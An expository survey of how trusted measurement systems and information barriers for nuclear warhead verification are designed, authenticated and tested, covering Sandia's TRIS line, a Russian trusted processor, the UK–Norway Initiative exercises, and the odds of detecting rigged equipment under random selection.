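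The host can't prepare the answers if the inspector keeps the key secret until the second step. The inspector also needs a trustworthy machine for the first step, which it could get by choosing at random among several copies. Tolk and Rembold note in *Verification of Operating Software for Cooperative Monitoring Applications* that a host can also use the software check to make sure the equipment collects only the data the agreement allows.

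Spinellis, writing about mobile phones and pay-television boxes, describes two ways a device with altered software can pass this kind of test. It can hash a clean copy of the original software kept in spare memory, or it can forward the question to an unaltered device and relay the answer. He proposes filling all empty memory with random data to leave no room for a second copy, and timing the replies to catch a relay. His method assumes that the cheater can't change the hardware, an assumption that fails if the host builds the machine.

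The steel can makes a relay difficult, but it would also conceal a second memory chip that the host installed before welding. The scan shows only that the can has not changed since the first scan, so the checks are useful only if the inspector knows what was inside when the welder closed it. Merkle, Weber and colleagues, in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, expect host and inspector to watch the welding together. Watching would reveal an extra chip on the board, but probably not an extra circuit inside a chip that looks genuine.

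### Recording and signing the template

Once the machine has passed its checks, the parties measure the reference item. They first cover the front of the detector with a tungsten shield and record the background radiation. Thorium inside the detector housing emits gamma rays with energies of 239 and 2,614 keV (thousand electronvolts), and the software uses the resulting peaks to correct the energy scale. The operators then remove the shield and measure the item for a fixed time. To produce the template, the red computer sorts the counts into 17 energy groups, subtracts the background and calculates the uncertainty in each group.

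To stop the host from replacing the secret template later, TRIS adds a digital signature. Host and inspector each bring a random number, called a seed, on a small memory device. The red computer combines the seeds into a private key, *x*, and uses it to sign the template. It also calculates a public key, *y*, which anyone can use to check the signature:

*y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*

Here *g* and *p* are fixed public numbers, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. For example, if *g* = 2, *p* = 23 and *x* = 7, then 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, so *y* = 13. Anyone could recover the 7 by trying one power after another, but this becomes infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

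Each party supplies a seed for the private key, so neither can work out the key from its own seed. If the host alone supplied the seed, it could recreate the key by itself and sign a template made from a fake. The red computer holds the private key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so nobody can sign a substitute template afterwards. The signed template goes onto a write-once memory device plugged into the red side, and the public key goes onto another on the black side.

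This protection works only if the software uses the inspector's seed, which is another reason for the hash check. Tolk adds that the computer that verifies the signature must be trusted. A signature doesn't hide the data it protects, so he also recommends encrypting the contents of any memory device that an inspector can handle. In *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019), the parties keep the template device in a sealed enclosure between measurements.

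### The matching rule

When the host later presents another item of the same type, the red computer first verifies the template's signature. It then compares the two sets of counts using reduced chi-square, which is the usual template score averaged over the energy groups rather than summed. If the average is below 4, the item passes. A Princeton device built around an Apple IIe processor later reused this rule.

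In each group, the software divides the squared difference by a variance (the squared difference to expect from a genuine item). This variance covers the randomness of radioactive decay plus an allowance that Sandia added because genuine warheads of one type differ slightly in their isotopes. In Seager's table, the allowance ranges from 1 percent for some of the main uranium and plutonium groups to 30 percent for a uranium-232 line that varies between items. The table excludes two groups from the score, one because small errors in the energy scale disturb it and the other because its main isotope varies in plutonium. The table has 16 rows because one joins two separate energy bands, and with the two exclusions, 14 groups count towards the score.

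The example below takes four groups and their allowances from that table. All the counts are invented, with the background already subtracted and its uncertainty ignored. Item A is genuine, but its plutonium is older than the reference item's. Item B gives off too few gamma rays from plutonium-239.

| Energy group | Allowance | Template | Item A | A's score | Item B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
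| 172–198 keV (uranium-235) | 1% | 10,000 | 10,150 | 0.7 | 10,150 | 0.7 |
| 350–390 keV (plutonium-239) | 1% | 40,000 | 39,500 | 1.0 | 36,000 | 67.8 |
| 600–711 keV (americium-241) | 20% | 5,000 | 5,900 | 0.8 | 5,900 | 0.8 |
| 936–1,090 keV (uranium-238) | 1% | 2,500 | 2,560 | 0.6 | 2,560 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | | 0.8 | | 17.5 |

Americium-241 builds up as plutonium ages, so item A has 5,900 counts in the third group, 900 more than the template's 5,000. The group's score is the square of this difference, 810,000, divided by the total variance. Chance contributes 5,000 + 5,900 = 10,900 to the variance. The allowance is 20 percent of 5,000, or 1,000 counts, which contributes 1,000,000 when squared. The score is 810,000 divided by 1,010,900, or 0.8. Without the allowance, it would be 74, and the machine would reject a genuine warhead.

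A limit of 4 is generous. If the variances are right, a genuine item should average about 1, and with 14 groups it would exceed 4 by chance less than once in a million measurements. This suits a treaty, since each false alarm could start a diplomatic dispute, but it also lets larger mismatches pass than a stricter limit would. Averaging over 14 groups also dilutes a mismatch in any one of them. If item B's shortfall appeared in a single group and the other thirteen each scored 1, the average would be 5.8, much closer to the limit than the 17.5 in the table. A real shortage of plutonium would probably show up in several groups at once, so the test is stronger than this case suggests. A cheat who knew the allowances would still do best to put the differences in the groups with the widest allowances.

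### NG-TRIS and 3G-TRIS

By 2010, Sandia had identified several weaknesses in its design. The multichannel analyser sat outside the can, which was undesirable for security and also meant that an altered analyser could feed false data to an unaltered processor. A programmable logic chip inside the can held configuration data that the hash check did not cover. The eddy-current scan was sensitive but slow, taking 20 minutes according to Merkle and colleagues, and it needed a complicated fixture to turn the can.

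In the Next Generation TRIS (NG-TRIS), the team moved the analyser and the high-voltage supply into the can. The logic chip took more work because its circuits depend on stored configuration data, and a change to that data could change the machine without altering the ordinary software. The manufacturer's proprietary tools could read the data out but would themselves have been hard to authenticate, so Sandia wrote its own routine. It requests the configuration 304 bits at a time and rearranges each block, because the layout varies from one address to the next. The 9-bit addresses allow at most 512 blocks, or about 19 kilobytes. With this routine, the hash covers all the firmware, meaning the programs and configuration data built into the machine.

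Merkle and colleagues tested flash thermography for inspecting the can. In this technique, a flash warms the surface and a camera records how the heat spreads. It revealed all but the smallest of the repaired holes within seconds. The researchers also put a tag of reflective particles across the weld. The particles settle at random, so the tag reflects a different pattern from each lighting angle, and a counterfeiter would have to reproduce every pattern.

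Sandia finished NG-TRIS in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which has separate enclosures for the red and black sides, with the detector now in the red one and the user interface in the black one. New light sensors removed the need for high voltage. The designers also turned the circuit boards parallel to the axis of the enclosure, so that an inspector can X-ray them more easily. This addresses part of the problem of checking what the host sealed inside, because the inspector no longer has to rely only on having seen the boards before the welding.

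The cryptography in the original TRIS is also outdated. It used the SHA-1 hash function to check the software and to generate the signing key. NIST, the American standards institute, dates the first serious attack on SHA-1 to 2005. The attack weakened its collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two different inputs with the same hash. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and plans to withdraw it from all uses by the end of 2030. It long allowed SHA-1 in keyed hashes and random-number generation, but NIST (2022) tells federal agencies to stop those uses too as soon as possible.

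A host could cheat a machine like TRIS by writing honest and dishonest versions of the firmware that have the same hash. This can work if the inspector's secret key is hashed after the firmware, because SHA-1 processes its input in order, and two versions that have already collided will give the same result whatever key follows. If the key is hashed first, the host can't prepare such a pair in advance. A newer hash function would remove this risk and would require only new firmware.

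### The Russian trusted processor

VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Snezhinsk, evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then began developing its own. In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, including Keith Tolk of Sandia, agree with the Americans that the device should process all the data automatically and release only a yes or a no, but disagree with them about which parts an inspector can trust.

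Sandia had chosen small commercial computer boards, known as PC-104 cards, because they are easier to inspect than a laptop. The Russian team rejected these boards. They have several layers, so an inspector needs X-rays to follow the wiring inside. Their main chips are in packages that make the board harder to examine, and they need an operating system. VNIITF planned its own boards with only two layers, which leaves every connection visible. It would use no operating system and write the software in assembly language, where each instruction corresponds to one processor command. An inspector could then compare the written program with the contents of the memory without trusting a compiler, the software that translates other programming languages.

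Sandia welded its housing shut and gave the inspector a way to check the steel. The Russian housing comes apart in sections, so that an inspector can see the modules, remove them and attach test equipment. In secure mode, opening it resets the processor, erases the secret data and cuts power to the measuring equipment. Because a housing in sections is harder to shield than a welded one, the designers added spring contacts and conducting gaskets. The parties would seal the Russian housing after each examination.

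Kryukov and colleagues also noticed a timing side channel. The time the processor needs to analyse a spectrum may reveal information about the isotopes in the object, so their device waits until a fixed interval has passed before it displays the result.

The team examines hidden switches more thoroughly than Sandia's 2001 paper does. They are confident that full documentation will expose any switch in the software, but not one in the hardware, because nobody can quickly compare the silicon inside a chip with its published description. In the worst case, the ordinary chips could together contain a "shadow processor" that monitors the calculation and changes the answer. The team recommends buying parts on the open market from different makers and testing them through a standard diagnostic port. They assume that a shadow processor may still exist, and try to stop anyone from switching it on.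 The housing blocks outside signals, and sensors inside it reset the machine if they detect a signal.

However, shielding can't close every path, because gamma rays have to reach the detector and the detector's output has to reach the processor. A host could place a weak radioactive source beside a fake warhead and design the shadow processor to respond to that source's energy. This trigger would look like ordinary measurement data and would be absent whenever the inspector tested the machine with other materials.

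### Host hardware with inspector firmware

Polack, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia (2020) point out in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that designs such as TRIS and TRADS give an off-the-shelf processor control of the whole system and access to all the data. They propose a chain of simple modules through which data flow in only one direction, so the processor near the end could not send the detector a command to alter the measurement. NG-TRIS records 1,024 energy channels and then reduces them to 16. In the new design, an earlier module would do this sorting, so the processor would never receive the full spectrum. The two parties could also supply alternating modules, so that each controlled the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

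Benz and Tolk (2018) argued in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that a system could be designed so that one party would trust a module provided by the other, even if the module was programmable. Sandia developed a version of this idea in its Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier, which is described in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023). The developers chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits users can configure for one task, because it has fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor. The same hardware could serve many kinds of sensor, so the parties would not have to examine a new barrier for each measurement.

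*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the host supplies the red hardware and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also supplies its own black side, and the red side communicates with both.

This removes some of the doubts that TRIS left. The inspector no longer has to search the host's software for a hidden switch, and it receives the result on its own equipment, so the host can't fake a pass by wiring a green light to a battery. The host doesn't have to let its secret data pass through foreign circuits, which might contain a transmitter or extra memory.

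In return, the host has to certify firmware written by the other party, which will read the secret spectrum and can send messages to the inspector's equipment. The firmware could leak information through its choice of message, at five bits per message if it could choose freely among 32. The host can limit this by restricting the output to pass or fail and fixing when the answer is sent, as VNIITF does. The host would still have to check that the firmware is not written to fail genuine items depending on a secret property such as their mass.

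The inspector has to trust the host's chip to run the firmware faithfully. A hidden circuit could override the result, but the host would have to know where the result appears in the inspector's design, which it will learn when it reviews the firmware. The inspector would therefore do better to examine and seal the hardware before handing over the code, though a circuit that targeted only the final output line could be built without the code. If the host also supplies the detector, it could falsify the data before they reach the firmware, and the inspector's program would analyse a false spectrum even if it ran correctly.

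## The UK–Norway Initiative

American and Russian weapons laboratories designed almost all of the equipment described so far, mostly for inspections between countries that both knew how to build a bomb. The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, addressed the harder case of inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, which will never host such inspections itself. British and Norwegian scientists jointly designed an information barrier and rehearsed the inspections it was meant for. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), this was the first time a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear state had tried to collaborate on this kind of research.

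The Norwegians wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could add to confidence that a nuclear state was really disarming. In 2005, at a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the British government had offered to work with others on verification. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, also sees party politics behind the offer. The Labour government wanted to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, and in March 2007 more than a quarter of its MPs voted against its plan to do so. Research on verifying disarmament gave the government something to show these MPs. Plant adds that this is not the whole explanation, since the ministers responsible had little enthusiasm for nuclear deterrence.

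The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads, worked with four Norwegian research institutes. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, acted as an independent observer.

### Torland and Luvania

The planners had to let people practise inspecting a warhead without showing anyone a real one, so they invented a treaty between two fictional countries, the Kingdom of Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and the Republic of Luvania, which did not. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs and invited Luvania to watch it dismantle one. The partners started with a single warhead because they considered it the easiest task (Hoibraten, 2011, *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration*).

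In the 2008 and 2009 exercises, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector, so the people guarding the mock weapon had no real weapon secrets to reveal. The exercises took place in Norway, in a "weapons laboratory" that the planners assembled from generic rooms and checkpoints like those any nuclear weapons complex might contain.

The Odin bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot fuel a nuclear explosion, instead of a plutonium pit. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this substitute let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. Cobalt-60 also made the measurement much easier because it gives off two strong gamma rays with well-separated energies, whereas many of plutonium's gamma rays overlap in the spectrum.

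### A barrier with replaceable modules

AWE built one prototype of the barrier, and two of the Norwegian institutes built another from the same design. This gave the non-nuclear side more practical experience than the Americans got from AVNG, which they helped specify but did not build. Each prototype had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit light enough to carry around a site. The unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays and checked whether they matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little. The unit deleted the data as soon as it showed the result.

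The British and Norwegian team built its unit from standard commercial components in separate modules so that an inspector could get at the electronics, whereas Sandia had sealed TRIS in a steel can. Before a measurement, the inspector may ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and can then examine the one removed. A host that can't predict which module the inspector will choose risks detection if it tampers with any of them. However, this is only indirect evidence about the unit that takes the measurement, because the host also supplies the spare, which the inspector has not examined.

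After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data, because it had handled the host's secrets. A hidden switch would be most useful in that same module. An inspector who wanted to examine a module of that type had to ask for one before the measurement and accept one that would not be used in it.

### The 2009 exercise

The exercises also tested managed access, which means letting people without security clearance into a sensitive building under agreed rules. The British inspectors first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate what they could do. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days.

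The Norwegian hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and escorted them everywhere. They covered anything that might reveal a secret, issued numbered notepads, and read the notes before releasing them. They also supplied all the equipment in the high-security area and made the measurements while the inspectors watched.

The inspectors were not allowed to see the bomb taken apart, so they had to establish where the pit was by other means:

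1. They swept the dismantlement room with gamma and neutron monitors to confirm that nobody had hidden radioactive material there, then put seals on the inside of the room.
2. The barrier checked that the container declared to hold the bomb gave off the expected gamma rays.
3. The hosts carried out one stage of the dismantlement in private and presented the part with the pit in a different container.
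4. The barrier checked that container. Ordinary detectors checked all the others, which could leave only if they showed no radioactivity.
5. The inspectors sealed the container with the pit and, once the dismantlement was complete, swept the room again.

If the information barrier shows a green light for the pit's container, no other radioactive material leaves the room, and none remains there afterwards, the host has had little opportunity to divert the pit. The barrier establishes only the first of these conditions, and the argument fails if the inspectors can't rely on the seals.

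The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors added a pattern that the hosts could not copy. They mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal and photographed the result. Later they photographed the seal again and switched rapidly between the two images on their own computer, which made any difference appear to blink. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. They also could not seal the covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement, whose covers could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out.

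The light turned green all four times the teams used the barrier. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and the host was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. Both sides had lapses. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams also identified several moments when the host could have cheated, although it could hardly have counted on them in advance.

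Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise. The participants pretended that this had happened earlier. In the script, each green light counted as evidence of weapons-grade plutonium, although the software actually tested for cobalt. Everyone involved knew this, but an inspector outside a real barrier would see the same green light whatever the software tested for. The four successful measurements therefore show that the barrier worked in the field and fitted into an inspection, but not that an inspector could have caught a dishonest host.

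The exercise also left the initialisation problem unsolved. Torland provided edited records of the bomb's history and let a few inspectors see its outer casing, but none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The two governments concluded that a non-nuclear state could help maintain chain of custody, but its role in confirming the original warhead remained unclear.

### A less helpful host in 2010

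The partners wanted more realistic security for the next exercise, in December 2010, so they moved to an AWE site in England. They used a low-security building that had no part in real dismantlement. This time Britain played Torland and Norway played Luvania. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had worked on chemical weapons inspections or nuclear safeguards, and others had been hosts in the earlier exercises.

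In 2008 and 2009, the planners told both teams to cooperate. In 2010, they told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests rather than volunteer help (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*). The Norwegians had to visit a storage building, learn about the containers, and work out how to use seals and an information barrier there in future.

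The inspectors asked for plans of the building, the container's dimensions and construction, background radiation readings and a look at all ten bombs. The hosts refused to release the building plans or container details because both were part of the site's physical security. They also worried that background readings might reveal what went on in the building, and deferred that question to later technical talks. They limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing explosives and radiation safety, though the limits also made the inspectors easier to control.

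The two teams hadn't agreed on what "the facility" meant. The inspectors thought their 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, but the hosts counted time anywhere in the building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing took up much of the visit. Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways and could not approach the walls, so they couldn't identify ways the host might remove material.

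Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy. Without knowing how the container was built, they could not judge whether someone could get around a seal or how the walls would affect a radiation measurement. They also knew too little about the room to rule out that the host would fake the result, perhaps with a radioactive source behind a wall. A perfectly authenticated information barrier would not have removed this doubt, because it measures only the radiation that reaches its detector.

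The UK-Norway Initiative's report on the exercise is more favourable, stating that the inspectors completed their objectives but with low confidence. The accounts are compatible, since the inspectors only had to "consider" a strategy. The low confidence is weak evidence of how an uncooperative host would affect a real inspection, because the planners designed the exercise to maximise intrusion by security and also changed the site and the teams. The specific gaps in knowledge are more informative, because a real host, however friendly, would have the same reasons to withhold details of a container's construction. Plant reports that some Norwegian participants called the exercise a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real.

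The teams made some progress on host-supplied equipment. The hosts offered a batch of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to dismantle and test, and watched the hosts apply the other to the container. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the second set at points on the way to the container, which would have given a cheating host a chance to swap the seals.

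### From cobalt to plutonium

After 2010, the partners developed the barrier further to measure plutonium. The new version first confirms that plutonium is present, then tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material. The American and Russian systems applied the same test using the inverse ratio.

In autumn 2012 the team tested the barrier at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, observed. The plutonium samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the barrier to improve its accuracy and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to evaluate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an object in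 a laboratory, but their 2015 paper gives no figures for these error rates. In 2016 the Initiative published the performance data, the full design and the software on its website.

Laboratory error rates are hard to apply to a real inspection because they depend on how close an object is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is ten parts of plutonium-239 to one of plutonium-240, and the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but error rates would depend on distance from the threshold in a similar way for any barrier of this type.

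| True ratio | Correct result | Chance of a wrong light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Green | Practically zero |
| 11 | Green | 2 percent |
| 10.5 | Green | 16 percent |
| 9.5 | Red | 16 percent |

In a laboratory, the team knows the true ratio of each sample and can look up the corresponding error rate. An inspector with a sealed container doesn't know the ratio, so can't tell how reliable a single red or green light is. Repeating the measurement would help but could also leak information. If the light turned green in 84 out of 100 measurements, the inspector could infer that the true ratio was about 10.5, which the host may regard as secret. The partners recognised that interpreting results for an object of unknown composition was the more important problem and were still working on it in 2015.

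The barrier also did not test mass, so even a small lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as a warhead component. The partners had proposed a mass threshold in 2010 but noted that the barrier could include one only if the host declared something about the mass.

### Why the team wrote the software twice

The project team wrote one version of the barrier's software in Ada, a high-level programming language, and another in assembly language to find out which would be easier for an inspector to authenticate. Both versions perform the same mathematical analysis.

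Each version makes part of that work easier. A person can follow the logic of an Ada program relatively easily, but a compromised compiler could insert a hidden switch that does not appear in the Ada source code. Assembly language needs no compiler, which is why the Russian designers at VNIITF also chose it. But assembly programs are long and laborious to read, so a mistake or deliberate flaw may be harder to notice.

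Comparing the two versions can also reveal errors, because if they give different answers for the same spectrum, at least one is wrong. The comparison would not reveal an error in the mathematics, because both versions would contain it.

Reistad, Syed and colleagues analysed the project's measurements of plutonium samples in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019). Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the spectrum. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they studied how other radioactive sources could spoil the result. Reistad worked at one of the institutes that had built the Norwegian prototype.

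Syed, Hustveit and colleagues reported more favourable results in a follow-up, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021). They applied the barrier's method to measurements of used reactor fuel and compared the results with those of PC-FRAM, an established analysis program. The two agreed well overall, though the many other radioactive substances in the fuel caused some differences. This suggests that the method is basically sound but that a host who controls the surroundings might be able to disturb it, as the Norwegian inspectors worried in 2010.

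Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the barrier is a "research tool" for learning how two parties can build and maintain confidence in equipment, and that it would be difficult to use in a real inspection for several reasons. Some designers argued that even this device was too complex to authenticate. The partners still came to believe in joint design, provided that the parties agree in detail on the data, the analysis and every aspect of the hardware and software. They also found that this agreement has to cover the conditions of use, because a host's safety rules may limit how long a device can run or bar it from the building.

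### Trust and confidence

The 2009 inspectors reported high confidence and the 2010 inspectors reported low confidence, but the partners realised they did not know exactly what either statement meant. They brought in researchers from King's College London, who defined confidence as what you know to be true, based on evidence, and trust as what you believe to be true because you expect the other party to have good intentions.

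According to Norway and the United Kingdom, warhead verification must be able to produce high confidence that a violation would be noticed, whatever the level of trust between the states. Trust does not ensure this confidence, because a state can trust another a great deal while having little ability to detect cheating. Confidence does not require trust either, since two hostile states with almost none can still be highly confident that they would notice a violation. Norway and the United Kingdom also warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse trust with confidence.

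By these definitions, some of the confidence in 2009 was trust. The inspectors praised Torland's cooperation as "exemplary", relations became friendlier as the days passed, and nobody had authenticated the equipment that produced the green lights. The 2015 paper lists a host's willingness to help among the factors that raised inspectors' confidence. Help is evidence when it gives inspectors facts they can check. Otherwise it is mostly a sign of the host's attitude, and a host that plans to cheat also has good reason to be friendly.

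To study this, the King's team and the Initiative ran exercises for students at a Norwegian nuclear research site from 2013. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on six of them, with participants from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The organisers controlled the technical information and human factors in each simulation and observed how these affected the inspectors' assessment. They collected questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and comments students made during play.

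King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security* reports that personal relations between inspectors and hosts influenced the outcome of technical assessments, and that a party could manage or manipulate those relations. Bowen, Elbahtimy and two colleagues argue in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018) that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. No inspection can provide complete certainty, so inspectors have to make a judgement, and their view of the host's intentions can affect it.

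The finding is plausible and fits the Initiative's own exercises, but the evidence is qualitative, and the students did not have to answer to a government for their mistakes. King's wrote its summary to demonstrate the impact of its research, and the summary does not give the size of the effect. Even so, the risk is serious enough for inspectors to take precautions. For example, they could agree before a visit on which observations would count as a failure, so that friendliness during the visit does not change the standard.

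### The Quad partnership

Plant, who helped present the barrier in 2016, considers the Initiative's early technical achievements slight compared with Britain's work with the United States. The two countries had cooperated on warhead verification since 2000, though without publicity until 2015. Their 1958 agreement allows them to share weapon secrets, so they could measure real warheads during dismantlement. In 2011 they rehearsed a monitored dismantlement at AWE's working warhead plant in Burghfield, using a realistic mock-up with actual fissile material. The Initiative had to use cobalt and laboratory samples. Plant thinks its value in the first years lay mainly in who took part, because it made cooperation on verification between nuclear and non-nuclear states seem normal.

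Later in 2015, the United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear bomber base in Suffolk. They used cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb, and followed realistic handling procedures. The inspectors monitored the withdrawal of warheads from deployment rather than their dismantlement. Plant considers monitoring withdrawal more politically significant because it could help with the next arms control treaty rather than with a distant stage of disarmament.

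The Quad has been less open than the Initiative was. As of 2019 it had given only general briefings on LETTERPRESS and published no detailed report. In 2016 the British government said the group would provide a model verification protocol, but by 2018 the four countries were promising "model verification strategies", a looser commitment. Plant suspects Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the new wording. He also estimates that Britain spent only £2–3 million a year on this research, while the budget for its nuclear weapons programme exceeded £40 billion over a decade.

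Cristina Varriale of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, surveyed European specialists on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* (2020), RUSI's summary of her findings, reports that they broadly welcomed Britain's verification work, but that a substantial share did not understand how the Quad supported British disarmament policy. The specialists considered political obstacles to disarmament more urgent than technical ones. The results also suggested that verification research would be seen as less valuable if no disarmament followed.

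By 2015, the Initiative had concluded that it could not judge a seal or an information barrier apart from the treaty, the buildings and the other checks around it. Researchers at King's and AWE have since pursued this idea with computer games and similar simulations. In *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification as a Systems Problem*, McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) treat a country's entire nuclear weapons programme as the thing to be verified, and assume that even an honest host will want to disclose as little about it as possible.

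## Building several copies and letting the inspector choose

A few months before the Norwegian inspectors chose seals at random from their hosts' batch, *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues) described how the same method could work for measuring equipment. The host is the last to examine in private the copy that will measure the warhead, and the inspector takes apart an identical copy that is never used on the warhead.

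In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues made this the core of a six-step procedure.

| Step | What happens | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | Both parties design the system and share the building and testing as far as they can | Certification and authentication |
| 2. Host certification | The host certifies several finished copies | Certification |
| 3. Random selection | The inspector picks one copy to use and one or more to take home; the rest become spares under joint seal | Authentication |
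| 4. Off-site examination | The inspector tests the copies it took home in any way it likes | Authentication |
| 5. Functional testing | The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site | Authentication |
| 6. Use | The chosen copy measures the declared items | |

The host certifies every copy before the inspector chooses one, and the inspector does not examine the chosen copy in private, so the host does not need to certify it again. The copies for dismantling can leave the country because they have never measured anything secret. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues assume in *Defining the Questions* that a host will never release equipment that has recorded secret data.

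In 2012 the procedure was still a proposal. AVNG had only partly demonstrated joint development, and the Los Alamos team wrote that the practicalities of random selection were not well understood.

### A design that both parties can examine

MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles. Ten of them serve both parties:

- a modular design
- simplicity
- openness
- no functions beyond the task
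- components that either party can fully inspect
- simple communication between modules
- details of the information barrier
- documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a replica
- written procedures for every aspect of the system
- protection against stray radio, light and sound signals

Two more matter mainly to the host: a fault must not release secrets, and no secrets may remain when the power is off. The last two, protection from unauthorised access and tamper-indicating features, matter mainly to the inspector.

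The ban on "black boxes" applies to both parties and covers procedures as well as mechanical and electrical parts. Taken strictly, it would exclude the Windows XP system that Los Alamos had finished four years earlier.

In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (2001), Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues had already worked out what such principles mean for individual components. Their guidelines were for the equipment that Russia was expected to build for the Mayak storage facility. They argue that an inspector who can't establish that a measuring system is credible would do better to skip it and trust the host's declaration about the containers, because the inspector would be relying on the host's word either way and the declaration would be much cheaper.

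Many of their guidelines aim to remove ways to trigger a hidden switch. An operator could send a signal through the length of a button press or the interval between two presses. A container's bar code or weight could also carry a signal if the system reads it. Under the guidelines, designers should therefore ground unused input lines, eliminate spare memory and clear the analyser's buffers before each measurement, so that the machine can't substitute a spectrum it stored earlier. Another concern in the guidelines is the mechanical iris that the Los Alamos demonstration used to steady the gamma-ray count rate. If the software calculates mass from gamma rays, it has to correct for the size of the opening, and a false correction would be an obvious way to cheat.

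Geelhood and colleagues want the inspector to compile the host's source code independently and confirm that the result exactly matches the installed program. A keyed hash like the one in TRIS could later show that the program has not changed. To allow random selection of hardware, the guidelines call for sockets for chips that an inspector may want to choose and for soldering down the others. Each production run must include the working system, spares, archived copies and several more copies for inspection, because random selection "will consume considerable spares".

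### The odds for a host that cheats

The Los Alamos papers don't calculate how much protection random selection gives. The calculation below assumes that the inspector's choice is truly random and that taking a rigged copy apart always reveals the rigging.

Suppose the host puts hidden switches in *r* of *N* copies. The inspector uses one copy and takes *m* of the others apart. The host cheats undetected if the copy in use is rigged and all the dismantled ones are clean, which has the probability

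(*r*/*N*) × C(*N* − *r*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, let the host rig two of ten copies and the inspector take four apart. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy is 2 in 10. One rigged copy is then left among the other nine, and the chance that it escapes dismantling is 5 in 9. Multiplying the two gives 11.1 percent.

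| Rigged copies out of 10 | Host cheats undetected | Inspector finds a rigged copy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

The host's best chance of success is therefore about one in nine, and with two rigged copies it is six times as likely to be caught. That should deter most governments. But a single successful draw could let the host cheat on every item that the copy measures. A host that rigged only one copy would also know whether it could safely present a fake as soon as the inspector had chosen. If the inspector picked the rigged copy for the measurements, all the remaining copies would be clean.

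If the host rigs just one of the ten copies, it succeeds one time in ten, however many of the other nine the inspector dismantles. Building more copies helps little unless the inspector also dismantles more. With 20 copies and four dismantled, the host could rig four and succeed 9.4 percent of the time, hardly less than before. With eight dismantled, its best chance drops to 5.8 percent.

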